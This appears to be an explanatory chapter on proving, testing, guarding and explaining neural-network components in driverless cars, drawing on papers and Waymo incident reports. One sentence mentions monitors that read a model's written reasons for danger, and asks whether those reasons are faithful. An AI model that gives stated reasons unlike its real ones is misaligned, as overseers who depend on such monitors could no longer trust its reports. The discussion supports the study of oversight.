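Research on local robustness grew out of the discovery that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker usually can't change the pixels in a driverless car's camera images directly, but can change the objects in front of the camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The network they targeted misclassified the sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames recorded from a moving car.

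A proof with a small ε does not cover such an attack. A white sticker on a red sign changes some colour values by almost the full range from 0 to 1, which is more than 100 times the 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 proof. The sticker leaves most of the image unchanged, whereas a local robustness proof covers tiny changes to every pixel.

Engineers could instead define *X* so that every pixel in one patch can take any value. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values, and bounds become loose when so many inputs vary over their full range. The proof would also have to cover every position of the patch, and a real sticker looks different as distance, angle and light change.

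Proof would be especially valuable against attackers. A failure that occurs once in a billion random images may be acceptable in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can search for that image and reproduce it. If a proof covers a set of images, an attacker will find no failures within that set. The attacker can still choose something outside it, so the protection depends on how well engineers predict what attackers will try.

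Small changes to an image were often enough to make the traffic sign networks in the competition misclassify it. The benchmark had 45 cases, made from nine images with five sizes of allowed change to each. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 cases, and no verifier proved the network robust in any of the other nine. One of the networks recognised 96 per cent of German signs in ordinary tests. Nine images are a small sample, and these networks are unusual because most or all of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1. But the results show that a network can be accurate on a test set without being robust to small changes in those images.

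### Joining proofs and tests with contracts

Engineers can prove things about some parts of a car but can only test others, so it makes sense to combine the two kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this with contracts, each stating what a part guarantees under a given assumption. For example, a contract might guarantee that a laser sensor's distance reading is accurate to within a stated error if there is no rain or snow.

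The main example is automatic emergency braking. The car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, a laser sensor and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear air, but the camera has no such guarantee.

When both guarantees apply, the median must be accurate, because it is either one of the two accurate readings or a camera reading that lies between them and is therefore also close to the truth. The proof holds whatever the camera does, so developers can retrain the camera's network without redoing the proof. Vin and colleagues also prove that a simple filter always brakes when the measured distance is too short. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and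 colleagues, 2025) also applies formal verification, to an inspection robot with a simple safety controller.

The proof about the median covers 35 per cent of the simulated situations. ScenicProver tests the rest in simulation and calculates a lower limit for the whole:

Probability of an accurate distance ≥ 0.35 + 0.65 × (lower limit from the tests)

It then has to combine perception with braking. If each part meets its contract with probability at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both do so with probability at least:

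*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

This is the same as adding the two failure probabilities. Unlike multiplying them, it gives a valid limit even if the parts tend to fail together. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes meet their contract at least 99 per cent of the time, so the limit for the whole car cannot exceed 99 per cent, however well perception performs.

Eight hours of simulation, combined with the manufacturers' guarantees, showed with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases. Without the guarantees, the same amount of testing gave 91.55 per cent. In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and the proof covers 53 per cent of situations. The combined method gave a lower limit of 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent for testing the whole drone.

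The researchers wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took a lot of time, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A separate program, Lean, checked the drone's proofs, so using Claude Code did not make them less reliable.

The guarantees hold only if the sensors and brakes perform as assumed, the different pieces of evidence are independent, and the simulator matches reality, which the researchers leave to future work. The simulated camera contains no neural network and only adds a little random noise to the true distance, so the tests do not cover a real detector's mistakes.

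Even if all these conditions hold, the gain is modest. For the drone, the limit on the failure rate fell from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, which is about what one would expect from a proof that covers half of the situations and leaves the rest to testing. A proof would have to cover about 99.9 per cent of situations to reduce the limit a thousandfold with the same amount of testing. In the braking example, the situations the proof leaves out involve rain, snow or a narrow vehicle ahead. One of the other two sensors may be wrong in these situations, so the median can depend on the camera.

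## Guarding the learned component while the machine runs

The proof about emergency braking holds whatever distance the camera gives. Engineers who take the dependability perspective can treat a whole learned controller in a similar way. They let it drive while its commands pass a simple check, and switch to conventional software when a command fails. They then have to verify only the check and the conventional software, which are both small.

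### One cycle of the control loop

Suppose a car updates its commands ten times a second. Each cycle has the same steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. A runtime monitor, which is a separate part that watches the system in operation, calculates whether the car could still avoid a collision after that action.
3. If it could, the car carries out the action.
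4. If not, a trusted fallback takes over, such as a routine that brakes in a straight line.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe a version for upgrading a machine that already has reliable control software. Their monitor checks the machine's state rather than the proposed action, and in each cycle it selects either the learned controller or the old software to control the next cycle. A monitor that checks every action also rejects good ones that its rules don't allow for, so checking the state gives the learned controller more freedom, though it also leaves less time to recover.

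If the machine has no other safety system, its developers must support three claims:

- The monitor detects that the machine is leaving its permitted bounds and hands over control before the machine enters an unsafe state.
- The old software can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old software fail, for example by overloading a computer that they share.

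None of these claims concerns what happens inside the network. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the learned controller could keep learning while in use. Driving records lose much of their value whenever developers retrain a network, but evidence about the guard remains valid because the guard stays the same.

### A safety condition with numbers

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the car's path at distance *d*. The car is travelling at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *b*, so it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The spare distance is:

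*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

While *h* is positive, the car can still stop in time. A monitor that waited until *h* reached zero would have to brake as hard as possible every time. A control barrier function avoids this. It is a quantity like *h*, together with a rule that limits how fast the quantity may shrink:

Rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

If α is 1 per second, a spare distance of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a spare distance of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. The permitted rate falls to zero along with *h*, so *h* can never become negative if it starts out positive. For a car with acceleration *a*, *h* changes at a rate of −*v* − *va*/*b*, and the rule becomes:

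*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

The table gives the limit for a car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles an hour) that can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Spare distance | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | Accelerating at up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | Holding the current speed |
| 15 m | 5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | Only full braking, at 5 m/s² |

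If the learned controller's command at 15 metres is to hold speed, the monitor can replace it with the gentlest command the rule permits, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. Passengers would feel the car slow down early instead of stopping abruptly.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 5 metres, which engineers must subtract from *d*. On a wet road *b* might be only 2.5, which doubles the stopping distance to 20 metres, so a monitor that assumed a dry road would brake too late. If the pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, *h* is negative from the start and the rule cannot prevent a collision. The hardest number to obtain is *d*, because the car gets it from perception.

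### Whether the input is familiar

One way to catch a bad value of *d* is to check whether the image resembles those the detector was trained on. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A common method compares the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for its training images and raises an alarm if even the closest match is far away.

The threshold is hard to set. If the monitor flags 1 per cent of ordinary images, a camera that takes ten images a second will trigger a false alarm about every ten seconds. Engineers can require the alarm to persist for a second before the car reacts, but a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time.

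The alarm also measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the network can be wrong about familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training images. A monitor has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one, but it will probably raise no alarm for the sign the network failed to learn, because that sign looks familiar. Similarly, a detector can miss a person in a dark coat at dusk even though the street closely resembles its training images.

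Unfamiliar images can also be harmless. On the first snowy morning of the year, a detector may find pedestrians well while the monitor raises an alarm at every image. Some experimental monitors check the reasons a model writes down for its actions for signs of danger, which raises the separate question of whether those reasons reflect how the model actually chose its actions.

### A range with a guarantee

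Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate, such as a distance, with a range that has a known chance of containing the true value. The range shows the guard how far off the estimate might be, which an out-of-distribution alarm doesn't.

Suppose engineers have 999 recorded encounters with pedestrians that they did not use for training. They compare the network's estimate of the distance with the true distance in each one, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 1.8 metres, the method gives this guarantee for the next encounter:

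Probability that the estimate is within 1.8 metres of the true distance ≥ 95 per cent

The new encounter brings the total to 1,000. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest. We can calculate this without knowing how the network works. A cautious guard would use the near end of the range, treating an estimate of 16.8 metres as 15 metres and starting to brake.

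Exchangeability is the condition that nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the 999 recorded ones. Formally, every ordering of the 1,000 encounters must be equally probable. This condition fails when the environment changes. If engineers recorded all 999 encounters by day and the car now drives at dusk, the new error is likely to be among the largest. If 30 per cent of errors at dusk exceed 1.8 metres, the range contains the true distance only 70 per cent of the time, and engineers cannot detect this from the recorded data.

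Recording some encounters at dusk restores the guarantee only on average. If 10 per cent of encounters happen at dusk, a range that succeeds 97.8 per cent of the time by day and 70 per cent at dusk succeeds 95 per cent of the time overall. Engineers can calculate a separate range for dusk if they thought to treat it as a category and collected enough examples.

Hodge and colleagues write that developers commonly make a closely related assumption, that training data and operational data come independently from the same distribution. They list several ways the inputs can shift even though what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. A camera may produce blurred images, its mounting may loosen and vibrate, or the fog may be thicker than anyone anticipated. Errors also tend to repeat in consecutive images of the same pedestrian, so engineers should count encounters instead of images.

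Engineers would also need at least 999,999 recorded encounters to guarantee a range that fails at most once in a million encounters. Even then, the range applies only to pedestrians the detector has found, because there is no estimate to put a range around for a pedestrian it misses.

### How the guard finds the pedestrian

The main objection to runtime guards is that a guard that gets a pedestrian's position from the learned detector cannot protect her when the detector misses her.

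Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guards use no machine learning for perception or action. The barrier function above doesn't meet this standard when *d* comes from a learned detector. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers can sometimes change the task so that the system meets it, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track instead of a lane shared with pedestrians.

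Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic about ordinary cars. They argue that collision avoidance needs only lidar or radar and simple rules, and that a car can stay in its lane by following a cable buried in the road. The cable would work, but installing it would mean digging up the roads. Their idea about collisions is more practical, because a guard doesn't need to know what an object is to avoid it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety system that ignores labels and surrounds every object with a generous "safety box". Such a guard might have braked in the Tempe crash, where the car's software kept relabelling the victim but its sensors had detected something there for more than five seconds.

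Simple perception also has limits. If a cardboard box is lying in the road, the learned system may classify it correctly and prepare to drive over it, but the simple guard detects an obstruction and brakes hard, endangering anyone driving close behind. A guard that does not classify objects also cannot easily distinguish a person about to step off the kerb from a nearby post. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect against side collisions at junctions.

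They also give the opposite argument. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can only brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to understand the cause. This is persuasive for a stationary object straight ahead, but less so for a cyclist approaching from the side, where the guard must choose between braking and swerving and either choice could be wrong.

### Two channels that fail together

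If neither the learned detector nor a simple guard is good enough alone, combining them should help. The benefit depends on how often both fail in the same encounter. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent:

Probability that both fail = 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The shared part contributes 0.05 × 0.001, and the other 95 per cent can still coincide by chance:

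Probability that both fail = 0.00005 + 0.00095² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

The pair is about 50 times as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested, although 95 per cent of the failures are still independent. A third channel with the same weakness in rain would barely help, because the 5 × 10⁻⁵ from shared failures would remain.

To support a failure rate close to 10⁻⁶ for the pair, an assessor would have to show that at most about one in 1,000 of one channel's failures is shared by the other. By the rule for clean records, this takes about 3,000 failures of one channel during which the other always worked. If a channel fails once per 1,000 encounters, collecting those failures takes about 3 million encounters. Demonstrating 10⁻⁶ for the pair directly would take just as many, as Butler and Finelli's argument about redundant software would predict.

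Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse parts are generally more reliable, but they find it hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case. Some situations are hard for any perception system, and such cases do not seem to become much rarer as developers work through them. They cite a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her several yards. They doubt that any training set would have included this, so two networks trained on different data could both have failed.

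Two separate perception systems will also sometimes disagree, and a car that stops at every disagreement will stop too often. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to maintain a single model of the surroundings, use it to predict what each sensor should record next, and treat a large prediction error as a warning. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the camera image, for example, the car might infer that another vehicle is hiding it and slow down. This method fails if all the sensors' software makes the same mistake. If it misses white lorries against a cloudy sky, for instance, the model predicts no lorry and the sensors find none, so the prediction error stays small and the car gets no warning before a collision.

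Overall, they recommend an arrangement borrowed from nuclear power stations, which have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a high standard. A car could have a learned controller, a second learned system used only for safety, and a simple emergency brake. The second learned system would often react early, perhaps by changing lanes, so that the brake seldom had to intervene. Its developers need to show only that it makes emergency braking tolerably rare, which is much easier than showing that it never misses anyone. The safety argument still rests mainly on the emergency brake, which has limited coverage.

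### When stopping is the hazard

A fallback has to leave the machine in an acceptable state. A driverless car that cannot continue safely enters a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Winther and Fredriksen point to railway signals, which change to "stop" when something fails. They argue that a learned controller that triggers its safety functions too often has a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

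Stopping is reasonable for a factory robot in a cage, but a stopped car can endanger other people. Pulling over is safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car must find the kerb and check for cyclists using perception that the monitor may have just rejected. Stopping in the lane requires the least perception but blocks the road.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in nearly a third of San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These requests built up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

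In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were ordinary waits in traffic, so the figures do not give a failure rate for dark junctions.

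The consequences for emergency services are in dispute. Waymo's filing mentions two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves. At a city hearing in March, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood described video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stopped Waymo cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* (KTVU) reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

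### What a remote worker adds

Remote assistance is another safeguard, and it does not miss the same things the network misses. A person viewing the camera images may recognise an unlit traffic signal or a police officer's gesture that is ambiguous to the software. That person cannot respond in time to a pedestrian two seconds ahead, so the car must already be in a safe state when it requests help. In the power cut, cars requested help at the edge of a junction and stayed there.

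The whole fleet also shares the channel, so a single event can overload it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote workers can answer 50 requests a minute and the cars normally send 20, so no car waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits six minutes. This fits Waymo's account, in which the cars had no notable trouble for the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

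Out-of-distribution monitors would have the same weakness if each alarm led to a call for help, because unfamiliar conditions such as snow or smoke could trigger alarms in every car in a city at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have gone dark. Waymo can also mark an area as having lost power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue of requests by removing some human checks while traffic is unusually disordered. Whether it makes junctions safer depends on how often remote workers used to stop a car from going at the wrong moment.

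Under the usual definitions of automation levels, a level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system needs a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if each car plans its movements without accounting for the others.

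### The Fourth of July and the federal letter

Robotaxis blocked each other again on 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. A disabled Waymo car stopped near the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, and other robotaxis queued behind it instead of driving round, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them were slow to realise that the queue was not moving. Waiting behind a stationary vehicle is usually sensible, so a monitor that checked each car separately would have detected nothing wrong.

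Some of the cars ran out of power and had to be towed. An electric car stopped in a traffic jam is therefore not in a completely stable state, because its battery may run out and leave it unable to move aside when the road clears. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stranded cars and no injuries, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported around a dozen. According to News Anyway, the stopped cars also trapped shuttle buses carrying people away from the fireworks. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures, although crowds and closures are foreseeable on the Fourth of July, even without knowing exactly where they will occur.

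Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews, though it did not give a count. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called the problem a functional insufficiency, said emergency scenes were not rare edge cases, and told developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, later said that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive a robotaxi away, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo and city officials had already agreed in March that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's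 transport authority.

A guard based on distance would not prevent most of the behaviour in the letter. A car can drive slowly into a fire scene, keep a safe distance from everyone and stop behind a fire engine without ever breaking the barrier function's rule. To stay out of the way, it has to recognise what the lights, cones and smoke mean. Lidar and a few simple rules cannot do this, so a monitor for emergency scenes would itself need learned perception.

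## What explanation methods produce, and whether it counts as safety evidence

If a safety argument has to include a learned component, it helps to know why the component gives the outputs it does. Explanation methods produce an account of this, which may be a coloured picture, a list of scores, an altered scene or a diagram of causes. The account counts as safety evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, and contains the kind of information the safety argument needs.

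### Weights that anyone can read

An assessor can read every weight in a network and still not know what it will do with an untested image, because a weight means little by itself. The two-neuron network from the section on mathematical proof is a simple example:

*y* = ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

The network gives the same output as the single neuron ReLU(*x*) for every *x*, so the second neuron only cancels half of the first neuron's output, even though it seems to lower the network's output. An engineer can work this out with a line of algebra, but nobody can do the same for millions of interacting weights.

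*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines explanation methods on behalf of the EU's aviation safety agency and Daedalean, a flight software company. The paper notes that a linear formula with fewer than ten meaningful variables can be understood without a separate explanation, whereas a deep network's weights have no evident meaning. Displaying the weights as pictures helps only a little. Noisy patterns in the first layer can indicate that a network needs more training, but a network with tidy patterns may still not work.

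### Heat maps

A heat map colours an image by how much each region affected one of the network's outputs, such as the score for "pedestrian". The simplest way to make one is to cover a small rectangle of the image, run the network again, record how far the score falls, and repeat across the whole image.

Grad-CAM, a popular method, avoids the repeated runs. Many vision networks produce a stack of coarse maps, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score would respond to a small increase in each map, averages this over all positions to get a weight α, and combines the maps:

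Heat map = ReLU(α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + …)

Heat maps can expose faults. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues trained a small network to tell wolves from dogs, and when it mistook a husky for a wolf, the map highlighted the snow around the animal. Cima and colleagues mention an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a type of helicopter with a cone-shaped part under its rotor, and explanation methods can help engineers discover such a connection.

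A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not why. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky, one explaining the label "husky" and the other the label "flute", and they looked much the same. If a map highlights a pedestrian in a dark coat, the network may have responded to her outline, her coat or the kerb behind her. If the detector misses her, an engineer can request a map explaining the low score it gave her only after somebody has noticed the miss.

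*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied two end-to-end driving models and found several ways heat maps can mislead when applied to them. Lighting and weather have no single location in an image, and a decision may depend partly on the car's speed, which is not in the image.

### Destroying what the network learned

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a set of sanity checks for heat maps. If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. The researchers replaced trained weights with random ones and, in a separate test, trained networks on images with shuffled labels. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

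Cima and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passed these checks and that a method called guided backpropagation failed. An assessor using guided backpropagation might have seen a crisp outline of a pedestrian even if the network had learned nothing about pedestrians.

A manufacturer could submit a misleading heat map in good faith. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) cites experts who pointed out that explanation methods can supply incorrect evidence without anyone intending to deceive. They added that certification has so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standards, and a misleading heat map could conform.

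Passing the 2018 checks shows only that a saliency map depends on the model's weights. More recent tests change a supposed cause of the machine's behaviour and measure whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

### Dividing a failure between glare and a wet road

SHAP, another widely used method, gives each feature of a case a score for its share of the result. The scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation needs a function *v*(*S*) that gives the result when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is:

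φᵢ = sum over every set *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

This is the average change in the result when feature *i* joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a car fails only when there is glare and the road is wet, and let *v* be the probability of failure. If glare is added first, *v* stays at 0, and adding the wet road then raises it to 1. If the wet road is added first, glare raises *v* from 0 to 1. Glare's score is the average of what it adds in the two orders, (0 + 1)/2 = ½, and the wet road also scores ½. If each condition instead added ½ to *v* whether or not the other was present, glare would still score ½.

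| How the failure arises | Glare alone | Wet road alone | Both | Score for each | Failure probability after removing glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both conditions | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Each condition contributes half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Either condition is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

The scores are the same in all three rows, so an engineer who had only the scores could not tell whether a sunshade on the camera would prevent all of these failures, half of them or none. Averaging removed the information that distinguishes the rows. Engineers can recover it by also reporting an interaction score, *v*(both) − *v*(glare) − *v*(wet road), which is 1 in the first row, 0 in the second and −1 in the third.

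Exact scores for 20 features would require more than a million combinations, so SHAP software usually takes shortcuts. Because it cannot remove glare from the actual street, it typically tests the effect of glare by substituting values from other cases into the model's input. The scores therefore describe the model, and apply to the street only if the model is accurate.

### Three levels of causal question

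The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is association, such as how often the detector misses pedestrians when there is glare. The second is intervention, such as how often it would miss them if somebody added or removed glare. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns a single past event, such as whether the car would have detected this pedestrian if there had been no glare.

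An answer at one level does not determine the answer at the next. A driving log may show more missed pedestrians when the wipers are running, but switching off the wipers would not reduce the misses, because rain causes both. In Pearl's notation, *P*(miss | wipers on) is high, while *P*(miss | do(wipers on)) on a dry day may be no higher than usual. An engineer needs an experiment or causal assumptions to get from the first probability to the second.

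### Rerunning a crash with something removed

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a case that would have altered its result. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) look for such changes by rerunning crashes in simulation. A neural network steers a car along a track with obstacles. After a crash, the researchers remove some of the obstacles and run the drive again.

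They distinguish two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that still produces the crash when all the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal prevents the crash. Neither may include an obstacle it doesn't need. In one crash they studied, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient. Removing only obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 prevented it.

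The distinction between sufficient and necessary explanations separates cases that SHAP scores cannot. When a failure needs both glare and a wet road, the two together are a sufficient explanation, and either alone is a necessary one. When either condition is enough to cause the failure, each alone is a sufficient explanation, and the two together are a necessary one, because both must be removed to prevent the failure.

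A scene with 19 obstacles has 524,288 possible subsets, so Yaacov and colleagues first remove obstacles at random to estimate which matter most, then search those. In two simulators, this took fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, although the saving was sometimes small. The explanations also helped them find altered scenes in which the car did not crash. With 400 runs per crash, these scenes were closer to the original than the ones two other methods found in almost every setting.

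A simulator run tests each explanation by confirming that the crash disappears, so the test does not depend on anyone interpreting the network correctly. But, as with test scenarios, the method covers only what engineers thought to list.

### Diagrams of causes

A structural causal model describes many cases at once. Engineers start with a table of drives, with columns for conditions such as glare and for results such as braking delay. An algorithm tests which columns remain related after it allows for the others, and uses the results to draw arrows between them. The engineers then fit an equation to each arrow or group of arrows. A simple model might contain:

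Detection confidence = *a* − *b* × glare

Braking delay = *c* − *d* × detection confidence

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that each unit of glare adds *b* × *d* to the braking delay. The output is a chain from cause to effect, with a prediction of what would happen if somebody removed the glare. The accuracy of that prediction depends on whether the arrows are correct. If rain affects both glare and braking but has no column in the table, the estimated effect of glare may include the effect of rain.

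### Signals inside the network

Other methods examine a network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons pass to one another. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes linear probing as a standard technique. Researchers train a simple classifier to read something from the activations, such as whether a car is ahead. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the part that plans the driving may not use it.

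One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations *x* into a list of features *z*, of which only a few may be active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from the list:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*₁*x*)), rebuilt *x* = *W*₂*z*

TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Researchers label each feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

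*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that plans a path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. Groups of features matched the instruction to go left, right or straight on with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The instruction is one of the model's inputs, which makes this result less impressive.

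In a more demanding test, Gagvani and colleagues edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features responded. They then increased each of those features directly and measured the change in planned braking. If a feature represents a reason to stop, the two results should agree. Their directions matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edits accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers call the agreement consistent, but acknowledge that some features that respond to the image do not have a clear corresponding effect on braking. They did not test the model in closed loop.

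Motzkus and Bernhard found that in one of their driving models, a feature for a car close ahead influenced the prediction of whether a path would obey traffic lights. They attribute this to training data in which a close car often coincides with a junction or a red light. A model with this shortcut might misjudge a light when the road ahead is empty, and engineers can test for this. In the other model, removing the rear camera's images left the features unchanged, so the model had apparently not learned to use that camera.

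Motzkus and Bernhard also report that switching off features associated with errors improved driving scores. But they warn that researchers generally cannot give every feature a clear meaning, so an assessor who finds no dangerous feature cannot conclude that none exists. Rebuilding the activations also loses information that can affect driving. Two of their autoencoders each preserved more than 99 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet the car's driving score was 0.50 with one and 0.55 with the other.

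Work on robots is at a similar stage. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers altered a robot's speed or the height of its movements by changing activations in the model that controls it. The paper recommends choosing which features to study in advance, so that researchers can check their results against a known truth instead of labelling whatever features they find.

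### What safety documents require of an explanation

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) compares what explanation methods produce with what safety documents require. It uses 19 criteria drawn from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 (a newer specification on AI in road vehicles) and AMLAS (a guide to machine learning assurance from the University of York). The criteria cover seven stages, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. One criterion requires a directed chain from an input condition to dangerous behaviour. A SHAP ranking fails this criterion however accurate it is, because it lists inputs by their contribution to the model's output without showing directed links between them.

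The researchers scored six classes of explanation method based only on the type of output they produce. One class is written reasons that a driving model generates. Another is causal methods, which include causal tracing and structural causal models.

| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
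| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A satisfied criterion counts 2 points and a partly satisfied one counts 1. For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues calculated the lead of the causal methods:

Lead = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score

For hazard identification, which has four criteria, causal methods led non-causal ones by (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5 per cent. The lead was 50 per cent for both data management and incident investigation. The paper set a threshold of 30 per cent and concluded that these three stages need causal output. At the other four stages, non-causal methods did at least as well. Lowering any single score by one step would not change which stages passed the threshold.

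The result depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the documents. Where a standard requires causal evidence, they took this to mean evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense, although it could also mean a well-reasoned account. They interpreted a duty to find insufficiencies in training data as a duty to find which dangerous conditions are under-represented. They acknowledge that other interpretations would lead to criteria that favour particular methods less. They scored the methods themselves and plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring. All four authors work for NVIDIA, which sells technology for driverless cars, and they used its data and driving model in their pilot. They say the criteria do not depend on any NVIDIA product.

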